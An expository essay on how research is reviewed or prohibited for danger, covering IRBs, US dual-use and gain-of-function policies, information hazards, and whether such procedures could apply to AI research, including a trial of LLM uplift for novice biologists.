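# Institutional Review and Prohibition of Dangerous Research, and Whether the Procedures Transfer to AI

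## What it means to review research for danger

Some research can do enough harm that people other than the researcher have a say in whether it happens. Reviewing research for danger means examining the harm it could cause and deciding whether it may go ahead, under what safeguards, and how much of it outsiders may read. University committees read plans for experiments on people before anyone takes part. Agencies that fund biology research ask whether a project could make a germ more dangerous, and may refuse funding or attach conditions if it could. Physicists, cryptographers and virologists have at times withheld results from publication, on their own initiative or under government pressure.

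Governments can also prohibit research by category. In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines this as work that makes, or runs a substantial risk of making, a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. According to the National Institutes of Health notice *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy also adds review and reporting duties for all life-sciences research.

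### Before, during and after the work

An authority can step in at three points: before the work starts, while it runs, and when the results are ready for publication.

Refusing a project before it starts avoids the most harm and waste, because nobody has yet run a risk or spent the grant. The institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts, reviews projects at this stage, as does a funding agency when it reads proposals. Under the 2026 policy, anyone who applies for federal money for life-sciences research must state in writing whether the project meets the DGOF definition. Reviewers at this stage can judge only a forecast, so the U.S. Government policy relies on what specialists would expect. A project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if they see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, but not if they consider the outcome technically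 possible but highly unlikely.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note in *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) that a project's dangers may become apparent only partway through, when a researcher makes an unusual finding. The funder can then withdraw its money, or the government can classify the work. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher whose project may have turned into DGOF research must halt at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. An IRB can also suspend a study after unexpected serious harm to its subjects. Such halts depend heavily on candour, because the researcher is usually the first, and sometimes the only, person to know what an experiment has produced.

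Prepublication review is the examination of a finished manuscript for danger before it appears. Reviewers at this stage know what the research found, but they can prevent much less, because the team already knows the result, the altered organism may be in a freezer, and colleagues may have heard the talk. Revill noted this problem in *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, a set of slides about a workshop, with the phrase "publication stage too late". The 2026 policy requires little at this stage. Journal editors "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review for manuscripts that describe potentially dangerous work.

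A pause is a temporary stop on a whole kind of research, whatever stage individual projects have reached. Researchers may agree to one, or a government may order it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a recent case. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed US agencies to suspend federally funded DGOF research until the government had worked out a new system of oversight. Under the July 2026 policy, the suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the new review bodies. They have up to 180 days to issue the guidance, so the suspension may last into January 2027.

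### Five questions about any procedure

Committees with similar names can differ in what triggers a review, who decides, what test they apply, whether the researcher gets a hearing before a restriction takes effect, and what sanction enforces the decision.

The trigger for review may depend on who funds the research, the method or the material. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a US federal department must conduct, support or otherwise regulate the research, and the research must involve a living individual. The investigator must either obtain data about that person through intervention or interaction, or use their identifiable private information or specimens. Other triggers use a list. In 2017, US policy on dangerous biology centred on 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual-Use Research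 in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* criticised the list for missing worrying work in newer fields such as synthetic biology and for holding up some work that needed no oversight. The 2026 policy has no such list of agents and instead uses outcomes and risk. It covers more research, but researchers now have to judge whether a description fits their project instead of looking up a name.

The decision may lie with the researcher, the institution, the funder, a government body or a journal editor. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the World Health Organization's 2022 framework for the life sciences treats the control of biological risk as a responsibility that all of these share. Sharing responsibility does not settle who makes the final decision. On an IRB, a majority of the members present at a meeting must approve the project. The 2026 policy requires more steps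 for research that might turn out to be DGOF research. The researcher and an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences, assess the risks and benefits in writing. They also write a risk mitigation plan, which sets the conditions under which the project may go ahead. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

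Some reviews weigh a study's risks against its benefits, while others determine whether it falls into a prohibited category. An IRB must find the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to the benefits they can expect and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce, so a valuable enough study can justify some risk. For DGOF research, the U.S. Government has already weighed the risks and benefits and concluded that nobody should undertake such work "in any circumstance", so reviewers have to determine whether a project belongs to that category. This still involves some weighing, because a footnote to the definition calls for setting a project's value for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm to society.

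Under the human-subjects rule, as it currently appears in eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, a board that refuses a project must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond in person or in writing. Under the DGOF policy, researchers can make their case in the assessment, which they help write, but the policy doesn't provide for a reply to a negative recommendation and leaves the federal body to write its own procedures.

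The 2026 policy punishes violations mainly through the loss of federal funding. A researcher and their institution can lose their current federal grants and become ineligible for new life-sciences funding for up to five years. This threat is severe for a university laboratory but weak for a company funded by private investment. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, though not doing so may count against them if they later seek federal money. The policy acknowledges that stopping DGOF research by everyone in the country would take further legislation.

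### Subjects, accidents and knowledge

Research can hurt the people it studies, as when a drug in a trial has a bad side effect. It can hurt bystanders through an accident, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. It can also hurt people far away when somebody uses its findings, such as a published recipe for a poison. A procedure designed to prevent one of these harms may not prevent the others.

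IRBs exist to protect research subjects. The federal rule in eCFR directs them to leave aside "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Suppose a psychologist studies how people form associations in memory, using willing volunteers who run no risk, and advertisers later use the findings to steer consumers into harmful habits. Under the rule, the board should not count that possible use against the study. An experiment that alters a virus in animal cells has no human subject, so it does not need the board's review. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, from a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that boards also try to reduce the risks research poses to living people who are not its subjects, such as the family of a volunteer in an infection study.

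In the U.S. Government policy, biosafety means the practices and containment that reduce unintentional exposure to dangerous biological material or its unintentional release, while biosecurity means protection against theft, misuse and deliberate release. A laboratory with excellent air filters and careful staff can maintain biosafety and still make misuse easier by posting the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen on the internet. No virus has left the building, but anyone with the skill to build the pathogen from its sequence now has what they need.

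Controls on misuse also have gaps. If a military laboratory keeps every result secret, hostile readers can't use its findings, but its virus can still escape through a torn glove. The DGOF definition would also miss a trial that infects volunteers with an ordinary strain of influenza without telling them, because the trial doesn't make the virus more dangerous.

### Information hazards and dual use

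*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher, catalogues such hazards but does not try to say how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of open information. His definition therefore identifies a kind of risk but provides no test for when to suppress information.

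Several of Bostrom's distinctions bear on how a review should work. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the sequence of a pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can exist without such details, since the thought that fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and showing that something is possible makes others more likely to try it. An attention hazard can arise from information that is already public, because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and benefits from any hint about which are the most potent. An editor who removes a paper's methods section removes the data but leaves the idea, and the visible cut may draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires in this way, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government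 tried to ban it.

He also points out that an information hazard may come from one's own side. A country that invests in new weapons produces knowledge that spies can steal or imitators can copy, and it may end up facing weapons it invented. He argues that slower research can sometimes be safer for a country that already has a comfortable lead.

Research or technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. That describes too much of science to serve as a trigger for review. US policy from 2012 until July 2026 therefore used a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

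### What AI research produces

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the process by which a model learns from data. When the model makes mistakes on examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage of training a large model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a very long list of weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers put their weights online for the public to download.

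A capability result is a finding or method that makes AI systems able to do more, or the same at lower cost. One example is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to refine another model, V3, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding the cost of V3's original training. The refined V3 had much of R1's ability in mathematics and coding.

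Finding a better method can take little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of high-end AI chip, can supply. Scher adds that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, so finding out which ideas matter at the frontier takes far more equipment.

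An interpretability result is a finding about how a trained neural network works inside. For example, a researcher might show which parts of an image model's early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and which parts of its deeper layers combine these into faces. The finding doesn't change what the model can do, though somebody might use it to build a better one. Both kinds of result are separate from a release decision, which is the developer's choice of whether, when and to whom to make a model available. A company can publish the method behind a model and keep the model to itself, or release the model and keep the method secret.

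### The question of transfer

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI governance can learn from fields such as biosecurity that have long governed dual-use research, including from their access limits and publication norms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports interviews with 130 people in academia, government, industry and policy, of whom 76% called the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern and 74% wanted clearer governance standards. Scher lists 28 ways governments could check compliance with an international ban on some AI research, including advance registration of research plans and prepublication review, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* favours controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions over restrictions on whole fields, and warns that human review can become perfunctory.

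The US government has so far not applied its ban on dangerous biology research to computation. The July policy provides for monitoring AI in biology but does not cut off its funding, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A researcher may use software to design a new form of a biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, and many AI projects have no comparable step from design to physical object. Extending the procedure to AI would require deciding what event could trigger a review, who could judge a training method or a finding about how a network works internally, and what sanction would reach a developer that needs no federal grant.

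## How an institutional review board decides

### Why boards exist

In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, began to record the natural course of syphilis in several hundred African American men, some with the disease and some without. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the infected men were not offered it until the Associated Press reported on their mistreatment in 1972. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any institution applying to the health department for funding for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up an institutional review board (IRB).

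The Act also created a commission, which based its 1979 Belmont Report on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The American Association of University Professors' *IRB Final Report* explains that the duty to obtain informed consent follows from respect for persons. Beneficence calls for weighing risks against benefits, and justice for choosing subjects fairly. In 1991 the health department and other federal agencies adopted joint regulations known as the Common Rule, now Subpart A of 45 CFR 46. The current version has applied to most new studies since January 2019.

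### Which studies need a board

A recent trial illustrates how these regulations apply to a protocol, the written plan of a study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, help beginners do laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to LLMs and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

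The Code of Federal Regulations defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It excludes journalism, oral history, public-health surveillance, criminal investigations and intelligence operations. The trial clearly meets the definition, and its participants are human subjects because the researchers obtained data about living people by intervening in their surroundings and interacting with them. A conversation counts as an interaction, and rearranging someone's environment for research purposes counts as an intervention. If the same team had put written virology questions to the models without human participants, no board would have needed to see the plan.

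Whether the Common Rule applies also depends on funding. Hong and colleagues thank three private funders and no federal agency, so the rule may not have bound the trial. The AAUP points out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its own version of the standards to research meant to win approval for drugs and devices, whoever pays for it. The team nonetheless went to Advarra, an independent IRB with no ties to organisations that conduct or sponsor research, which approved the protocol and every amendment to it.

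The Common Rule exempts eight categories of research on people, among them ordinary classroom research, many surveys and interviews, taste tests of wholesome food, and "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, and must be unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect or to offend or embarrass the subjects. Having subjects solve puzzles under different noise conditions qualifies, but having them handle human cells in a laboratory for eight weeks would not. A board still does a limited review for a few of the categories, mostly to check that the researchers will protect people's privacy.

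### Expedited review

A study that is not exempt may avoid a full meeting if it poses no more than minimal risk and is of a kind that the health department lists as eligible. Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort does not exceed what people encounter in daily life or in routine medical and psychological examinations. *Expedited Review Procedures Guidance* (2003), from the department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), tells boards not to add to the list or extrapolate from it, so a new study that poses minimal risk but is not on the list has to go to the full board.

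In the expedited procedure, which is used for low-risk studies, the chair or one or more experienced members review the protocol on the board's behalf. They can approve it, require changes as a condition of approval, or refer it to the full board, but only the full board can disapprove it, at a meeting. A single reviewer may therefore approve a study too hastily, though the risk to subjects is small. The rule also prevents one hostile or overcautious reviewer from rejecting a study alone.

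A reviewer who dislikes a study can still demand changes that the investigator finds unworkable, and the regulations don't limit the number of rounds of changes. The formal ban on a reviewer refusing a study helps most when the investigator rejects the changes and the reviewer has to send the file on.

Boards handle much of their work through expedited review and exemption. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* examined COVID-19 protocols at a group of US institutions at the start of the pandemic and found that boards could use one of these two routes for the vast majority.

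It is debatable whether the LLM trial would have qualified. Its materials were mild, but few people encounter human kidney cells and genetic-engineering reagents in daily life, so a cautious board would probably have discussed the trial at a meeting.

### The full board

An IRB has at least five members, with varied backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns and at least one mainly nonscientific concerns. At least one must have no connection with the institution, either personally or through close family. The rules do not bar one person from being both the nonscientific and the outside member. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. A board can invite specialists to help with an unfamiliar subject, but they do not vote.

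A board can meet only if a majority of its members are present, including a nonscientist. A majority of those present must vote for a study to approve it, so a tie is not enough. On a board of nine, five members make a quorum and three of them can approve a study. On the smallest permitted board, three members make a quorum and two can approve.

The board can approve a study only if it finds that the study meets all the criteria in section 46.111. It weighs the risks against the benefits and the knowledge the study may produce, and checks that the researchers minimise risks through sound design, select subjects equitably, and obtain and document informed consent. Where appropriate, the plan must also provide for monitoring the data for signs of harm and for protecting privacy. It must include extra safeguards for subjects vulnerable to coercion, such as children or prisoners.

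Applied to the trial, these criteria lead to fairly concrete questions:

- Could the work make anyone ill? The researchers had screened the human cells for pathogens, and the bacterial strain and the viral vector that participants handled do not cause disease. Everyone took biosafety training before starting.
- Was consent free? Participants agreed in writing, and the recruitment material told them that they could leave without losing pay for time already spent. They also received a bonus for completing the protocol, and a board would want to know whether it was large enough to keep someone at the bench who wanted to stop.
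- Who could see the data? Software recorded participants' searches, chats and screen time. The team used coded identities, but a chat log can reveal a lot about the person who wrote it.
- Was the selection fair? The team advertised at universities, on social media and at community events, and 81% of those who joined were undergraduates.

On the benefit side, the board could count what the trial would teach about the risks of AI in biology.

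### After approval

Approval covers the protocol as the board saw it. Researchers must get the board's agreement before changing it, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to subjects. In the LLM trial, few participants could meet the accuracy standard in the first task, measuring small volumes of liquid, so on the second day the team introduced a looser standard that let people move on. A board can handle a minor amendment like this through the expedited procedure.

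The full board must review approved studies again at least once a year, and more often if the risk warrants it. Studies that went through expedited review normally don't need this continuing review, nor do those with only data analysis left. The eight-week trial ended long before an annual review would have been due. The board may also send someone to observe the research or how investigators obtain consent.

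The board may suspend or end its approval if the research departs from the board's requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. It must give its reasons and promptly inform the investigator, the institution and the federal department.

### Refusal and the right to reply

A board that refuses a study must give the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond, so it has to identify a defect in the study. An investigator who learns that the board objects to a blood test can drop the test or show that it is safer than the members thought. The board also decides before any work has begun, so its decision can still change whether and how the study is done.

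The Common Rule gives investigators an explicit right to respond only when a board disapproves their research, and the response goes to that same board. The rule provides no outside appeal, and section 46.112 prevents the institution's officials from approving research that its IRB has not approved. A board that requires modifications must notify the investigator in writing and record its reasons in its minutes, but it has no express duty to hear a counterargument, and neither does a board that suspends research. In practice, investigators and boards routinely correspond about modifications, but this is a custom with less formal protection than the right to respond to a disapproval.

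### The rule on long-range effects

Under Section 46.111, the board should also not weigh the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. The regulation's example is a study's possible effect on public policy.

The best reason for the rule is that if boards could count the social consequences of a finding as a risk, they could block research because they feared what it might show. Suppose a team wants to test whether supplying clean needles to drug users reduces infections. A board member who opposes such programmes might accept that the trial is safe for its subjects and still vote against it, because a good result would encourage more such programmes. Research on behavioural genetics or adolescent sexuality invites similar objections. The rule leaves debate about these consequences to legislatures, journals and the public.

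Boards are also poorly equipped to forecast how people will use knowledge. IRBs are not required to include anyone with expertise in security, economics or technological forecasting, and even experts make large errors. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core sequence of three tasks. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. A board estimating the danger of the results in early 2025 would have had good reason to expect LLMs to more than double beginners' success, but the trial found no significant difference.

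One objection to the rule is that the importance of the knowledge counts in a study's favour, but the harm that the same knowledge could do does not count against it. Chapman, quoted by the journalist Kusterbeck, says the duties of IRBs include "ensuring that the benefits to society and participants exceed risks to participants", which counts benefits to society but not risks to it. Another objection is that research can affect members of a group who never agreed to take part. For example, genetic research with some members of a Native American tribe can produce a finding that affects the whole tribe. The participants' consent does not settle whether the tribe should bear that risk.

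The criterion concerns risks to subjects, and the victims of misuse would mostly be strangers. It would therefore not help much to argue that a recipe somebody could misuse the week after publication has a short-range effect, even though the regulation does not define "long-range". Section 46.112 is more useful to a critic because it allows officials of the institution to reject a study that the board has approved. A university president could refuse a project over its likely misuse without violating the Common Rule, although no regulation described here requires anyone at the university to consider misuse.

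The rule seems right for findings whose danger lies in what voters or officials might conclude from them, since an IRB should not protect the public from evidence. It is much harder to defend for technical details that enable a specific harm, where the objection is to what a reader could do with the information, whatever the reader's politics. The regulation treats both the same way, so someone other than the IRB has to deal with the technical details.

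### Who weighed the publication of the trial

Hong and colleagues report that the LLM trial had a separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The team also thanks an institutional biosafety committee, which deals with the hazards of biological materials in the laboratory.

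The advisory board had both benefits and risks to consider. Four people in the LLM group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence, which gave no sign that LLMs produce more capable novices. But the LLM group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Policymakers can use these results to judge how worried to be about models from mid-2025. The paper also describes where beginners got stuck and which resources they found most useful, which might interest someone with bad intentions. The harm looks small because the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so participants never carried out a complete workflow.

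If the trial had found a large effect, the decision to publish would have been harder, and a weakness in the advisory board's membership would have mattered. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the kind of model the trial tested. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and nothing suggests that they influenced the decision to publish. Still, an IRB would probably have treated a funder's representative as having a conflicting interest and barred that person from the decision. The Common Rule did not require the advisory board, so it set no standard for the board's membership, and another team could run a similar trial without such a board.

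### How well boards perform

Abbott and Grady described *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011) as the first published systematic review of research on US boards. It appeared 37 years after the National Research Act.

Researchers can test whether boards are consistent with each other, because a study at several hospitals used to need approval at each. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a review of the evidence from the same year, found that boards sometimes asked for different and even competing revisions to identical protocols, and that some of their decisions departed from federal guidance. It concluded that the evidence was good enough to show that review imposes a burden but too thin to estimate its size, beyond saying that review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. Since January 2020 the Common Rule has required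 most US studies at more than one institution to rely on a single IRB for their US sites. This spares researchers contradictory instructions, but the single board can still be wrong, and the change removes the easiest way to check its decision, which was to compare it with other boards' decisions on the same protocol.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. Panels requested changes to the consent document in 88% of the reviews. Outright refusals were probably few, since a panel that has decided to reject a study has little reason to correct its consent form. The panels were less thorough about risk. Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, and 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways of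 reducing it.

These figures come from large medical centres, and members may have weighed some points silently when they read the files. Still, the figures suggest that boards spend much of their effort on the wording of a form and can neglect the central judgement required by section 46.111. The article also argues that panels exceed their remit when they ask investigators to change their research designs. That criticism is weaker, because the regulation requires boards to minimise risk through sound research design.

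Delay is harder to attribute to the boards. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* cites a large multi-site study in which the median time from the kickoff call to approval by a central IRB was 216 days, and a stroke trial in which the median time from the first submission to a regulatory authority to the opening of a site was 784 days. These are long waits for patients who could benefit from the treatment, but neither figure isolates the time a protocol spends with a board. The first may include time researchers spend preparing documents, and the second includes time spent with regulators and setting up hospitals.

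It is even harder to find out whether review protects research subjects. The FDA and OHRP oversee about 2,300 US boards. GAO found that OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year and that the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At that rate, inspectors would need about 17 years to visit every board once. The inspections check whether boards follow the regulations, and neither agency had assessed how well boards protect subjects. GAO acknowledged that no validated measure exists and that boards are one of several safeguards. It recommended that the health department find ways to measure boards' effectiveness, and the department agreed. SACHRP (2023) approved its own recommendation in response that October.

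GAO has tested independent boards directly once. In 2009 it reported that it had approached three of them with a study of a medical device it had invented, and one approved the study. It had also registered a fictitious IRB with OHRP. Three boards are a tiny sample, and the one that approved the study later closed. But independent boards, some of them with private equity investors, reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Some policymakers worry that a board that earns money by reviewing studies has an incentive to be lenient.

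### Critics and defenders

In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), a history of the regulations, Zachary Schrag argues that officials designed the rules around medical experiments, then extended them to interviews, surveys and fieldwork without adequately consulting social scientists or showing that such work did comparable harm. The current Common Rule partly addresses this criticism, since it no longer treats oral history and journalism as research and exempts many surveys and interviews.

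Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the whole system does more harm than good, because serious harm to research subjects is rare while boards delay or distort studies that could save lives. He also objects that boards decide by vague standards, with little accountability and no proper appeal. The last complaint is consistent with the text of the regulations, under which the investigator's reply goes back to the board that rejected the study.

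Defenders of IRBs dispute the evidence that review slows research. In the exchange over delays, Tsan claimed that there was no evidence that IRB review delays clinical trials, while allowing that it might have caused some delay in the past. The first claim is too strong given the published studies of slow approvals, though Tsan's opponent hasn't shown how much of the delay the boards cause. A better defence is that the benefits of review are hard to see. Researchers who know that a board will read their plans may never propose the dangerous version of a study, and a count of rejected protocols would miss that. But this also makes the defenders' case hard to prove, and nobody has measured how much harm the boards prevent.

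The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that some of the delay is avoidable. Institutions reviewed pandemic protocols first, held extra meetings and set up special panels, and boards still raised their usual kinds of concern. Much of an ordinary wait may therefore be time in a queue, which more staff could shorten without changing what the board examines. But moving some studies forward makes others wait, so the pandemic doesn't show that boards could handle every protocol this way with the people they have.

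## How dual-use biology is reviewed project by project

An IRB is not allowed to consider the harm that strangers could do with a study's findings. For part of biology, the US government had other reviewers assess that risk one project at a time. It built this system between 2004 and 2024 and replaced it in July 2026 with the policy that bars funding for DGOF research. The rules described here are no longer in force, although the new policy kept the institutional review entity (IRE) and the risk mitigation plan.

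### From experiments of concern to two lists

In 2004 the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink Report. According to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), the report described the risks of dual-use life science and recommended ways to review "experiments of concern". This approach focuses on what an experiment does to a germ. A laboratory can grow a deadly bacterium for years to test vaccines without learning much that would help an attacker, but a single experiment that makes the bacterium harder to treat might help an attacker a great deal.

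The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use questions, later helped to establish the term dual-use research of concern (DURC). In March 2012 the United States Government (2012) issued a policy that told federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded or conducted. The policy covered 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, botulinum neurotoxin, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. It also listed seven effects. An experiment was on this second list if it would:

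- make the agent or toxin more harmful;
- disrupt immunity to it, or a vaccine against it, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
- make it resistant to useful drugs or other countermeasures, or harder to detect;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- change which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- make a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreate a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated.

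A project qualified for review only if it matched both lists. The policy did not cover work that made an unlisted virus more transmissible, or work that only sequenced samples of Ebola virus. Checking a project against the lists was meant to be fairly mechanical. If it matched both, reviewers then had to judge whether it met the definition of DURC, which required that someone could directly misapply the project's results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

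The 2012 policy made the funding agencies responsible for this review. The United States Government (2014) extended the responsibility to universities and other research institutions, with effect from September 2015. The policy covered any US institution that received federal money for life-science research and worked with any of the 15 agents, even if a private donor paid for the work with those agents. The government encouraged, but did not require, institutions without federal life-science funding to set up similar procedures.

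### One project, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory studies the plague bacterium and plans an experiment that may leave it resistant to an antibiotic. Under the 2014 policy, the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, had to notify the IRE as soon as the research involved a listed agent, even if none of the seven effects applied. The notification included the investigator's own assessment of whether any did.

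The IRE's members needed scientific expertise and some knowledge of biosafety, biosecurity and federal policy. The IRE could be a new committee, an existing biosafety committee or an outside body, including a commercial one. Anyone who took part in the project or had a direct financial interest in it could not help review it, except to answer questions. The Common Rule requires an IRB to include a nonscientist and a member from outside the institution, but the policy required neither for an IRE.

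The committee first verified that the project used a listed agent. It then reviewed the investigator's assessment and made the final decision on whether any of the effects applied. If none did, the review ended, though the investigator had to keep watching for changes. The plague experiment would match the effect concerning drug resistance, so the committee would assess the risk and decide whether the work was DURC. It would presumably worry more about resistance to a standard plague treatment than about resistance to a drug doctors never use against the disease.

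If the committee decided that the experiment was DURC, it also identified the expected benefits. It then drafted a risk mitigation plan with the investigator and the funding agency. The 2012 policy suggested what such a plan might contain:

- a change in the design or conduct of the experiment;
- tighter biosafety or security;
- tests of whether existing medical countermeasures work against the altered agent;
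- an agreement on what the researchers will communicate, when, and possibly to whom.

The last of these let the parties discuss publication before there was anything to publish. If such measures could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask the researchers to remove details from their papers, classify the research, or refuse or stop funding it.

The funding agency had to approve the plan and any later changes to it, and the institutional review entity had to review the plan at least once a year while the project ran. The policy banned no category of experiment. NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of answers to common questions, stressed that a finding of dual use research of concern did not in itself mean that scientists should not do the research or communicate it.

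Investigators had several chances to argue their case. The IRE had to keep up a dialogue with them while it assessed the risk and wrote the plan, and the institution had to let them appeal internally against a finding of DURC. A funding agency that disagreed with the institution had to consult it before making a final decision. But the 2014 policy did not give investigators a separate appeal against the funder.

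An institution that broke the rules could lose federal money for the project and for its other life-science research. Because one laboratory's breach could end the grants of other laboratories there, the university had a reason to make sure its staff complied.

### Deadlines and work during the review

The 2014 policy set time limits for most of these steps. A revised policy (United States Government, 2024) kept some of those limits and allowed more time for the funder's review, but it never took effect as planned.

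| Step | 2014 policy | 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Institution notifies the funder of the result of its review | Within 30 days of the review | Within 30 days of the review |
| Institution sends the funder a risk mitigation plan | Within 90 days of the finding | Within 90 days of the finding |
| Funder completes its review of the plan | Within 60 days, with an initial response within 30 | Within 90 days, as far as practicable |
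| Institution reviews the plan again | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Institution reports a breach of the policy | Within 30 days | Within 30 days of learning of it |

Under the 2014 policy, up to 150 days could pass between a finding of dual-use research of concern and an approved risk mitigation plan, even if everyone met the deadlines. The institutional review entity had no deadline for reaching that finding.

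Researchers were not allowed to conduct DURC until the plan was approved. But this restriction applied only once the IRE had found that the research was DURC, and the policy had no rule for the period between the investigator's notification and that finding. Plague research already under way could therefore continue until the IRE made its decision, whereas a study that needs an IRB's approval cannot start without it. The gap mattered less for new proposals, because the funding agency had to complete its own risk assessment of any DURC before deciding whether to fund it.

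The 2024 policy would have closed the gap for work in progress. An investigator who realised during an experiment that it might fall within the policy had to halt it and notify the institution and the funder. The restriction applied to specific experiments, so the team could continue the harmless parts of its project. Under a stricter sample form from COGR, an association of research institutions, investigators who answered yes to any screening question were not to proceed with the research until they had guidance from the IRE.

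### The separate review of enhanced pandemic pathogens

In 2017 the government added a further review for a much smaller group of projects, those involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are germs that could cause a pandemic and have been made more transmissible or more virulent. GAO noted in a January 2023 report on this oversight that doubts about existing controls had arisen partly from research that made influenza spread more easily between mammals, as in the disputed H5N1 bird flu papers.

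The new procedure was named P3CO after the White House guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". The health department, HHS, adopted it as a framework for its own agencies. An agency that wanted to fund a project had to refer it to HHS if the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. A group there then weighed the risks and benefits. According to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, the group's recommendation did not bind the agency.

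The group had very few cases. GAO counted three proposals between 2017 and January 2023, all referred by NIH, while an HHS web page gives a total of four. At least two of the four were older than the framework. They had gone through scientific peer review in 2013, and the 2014 funding pause had then stopped part of the work.

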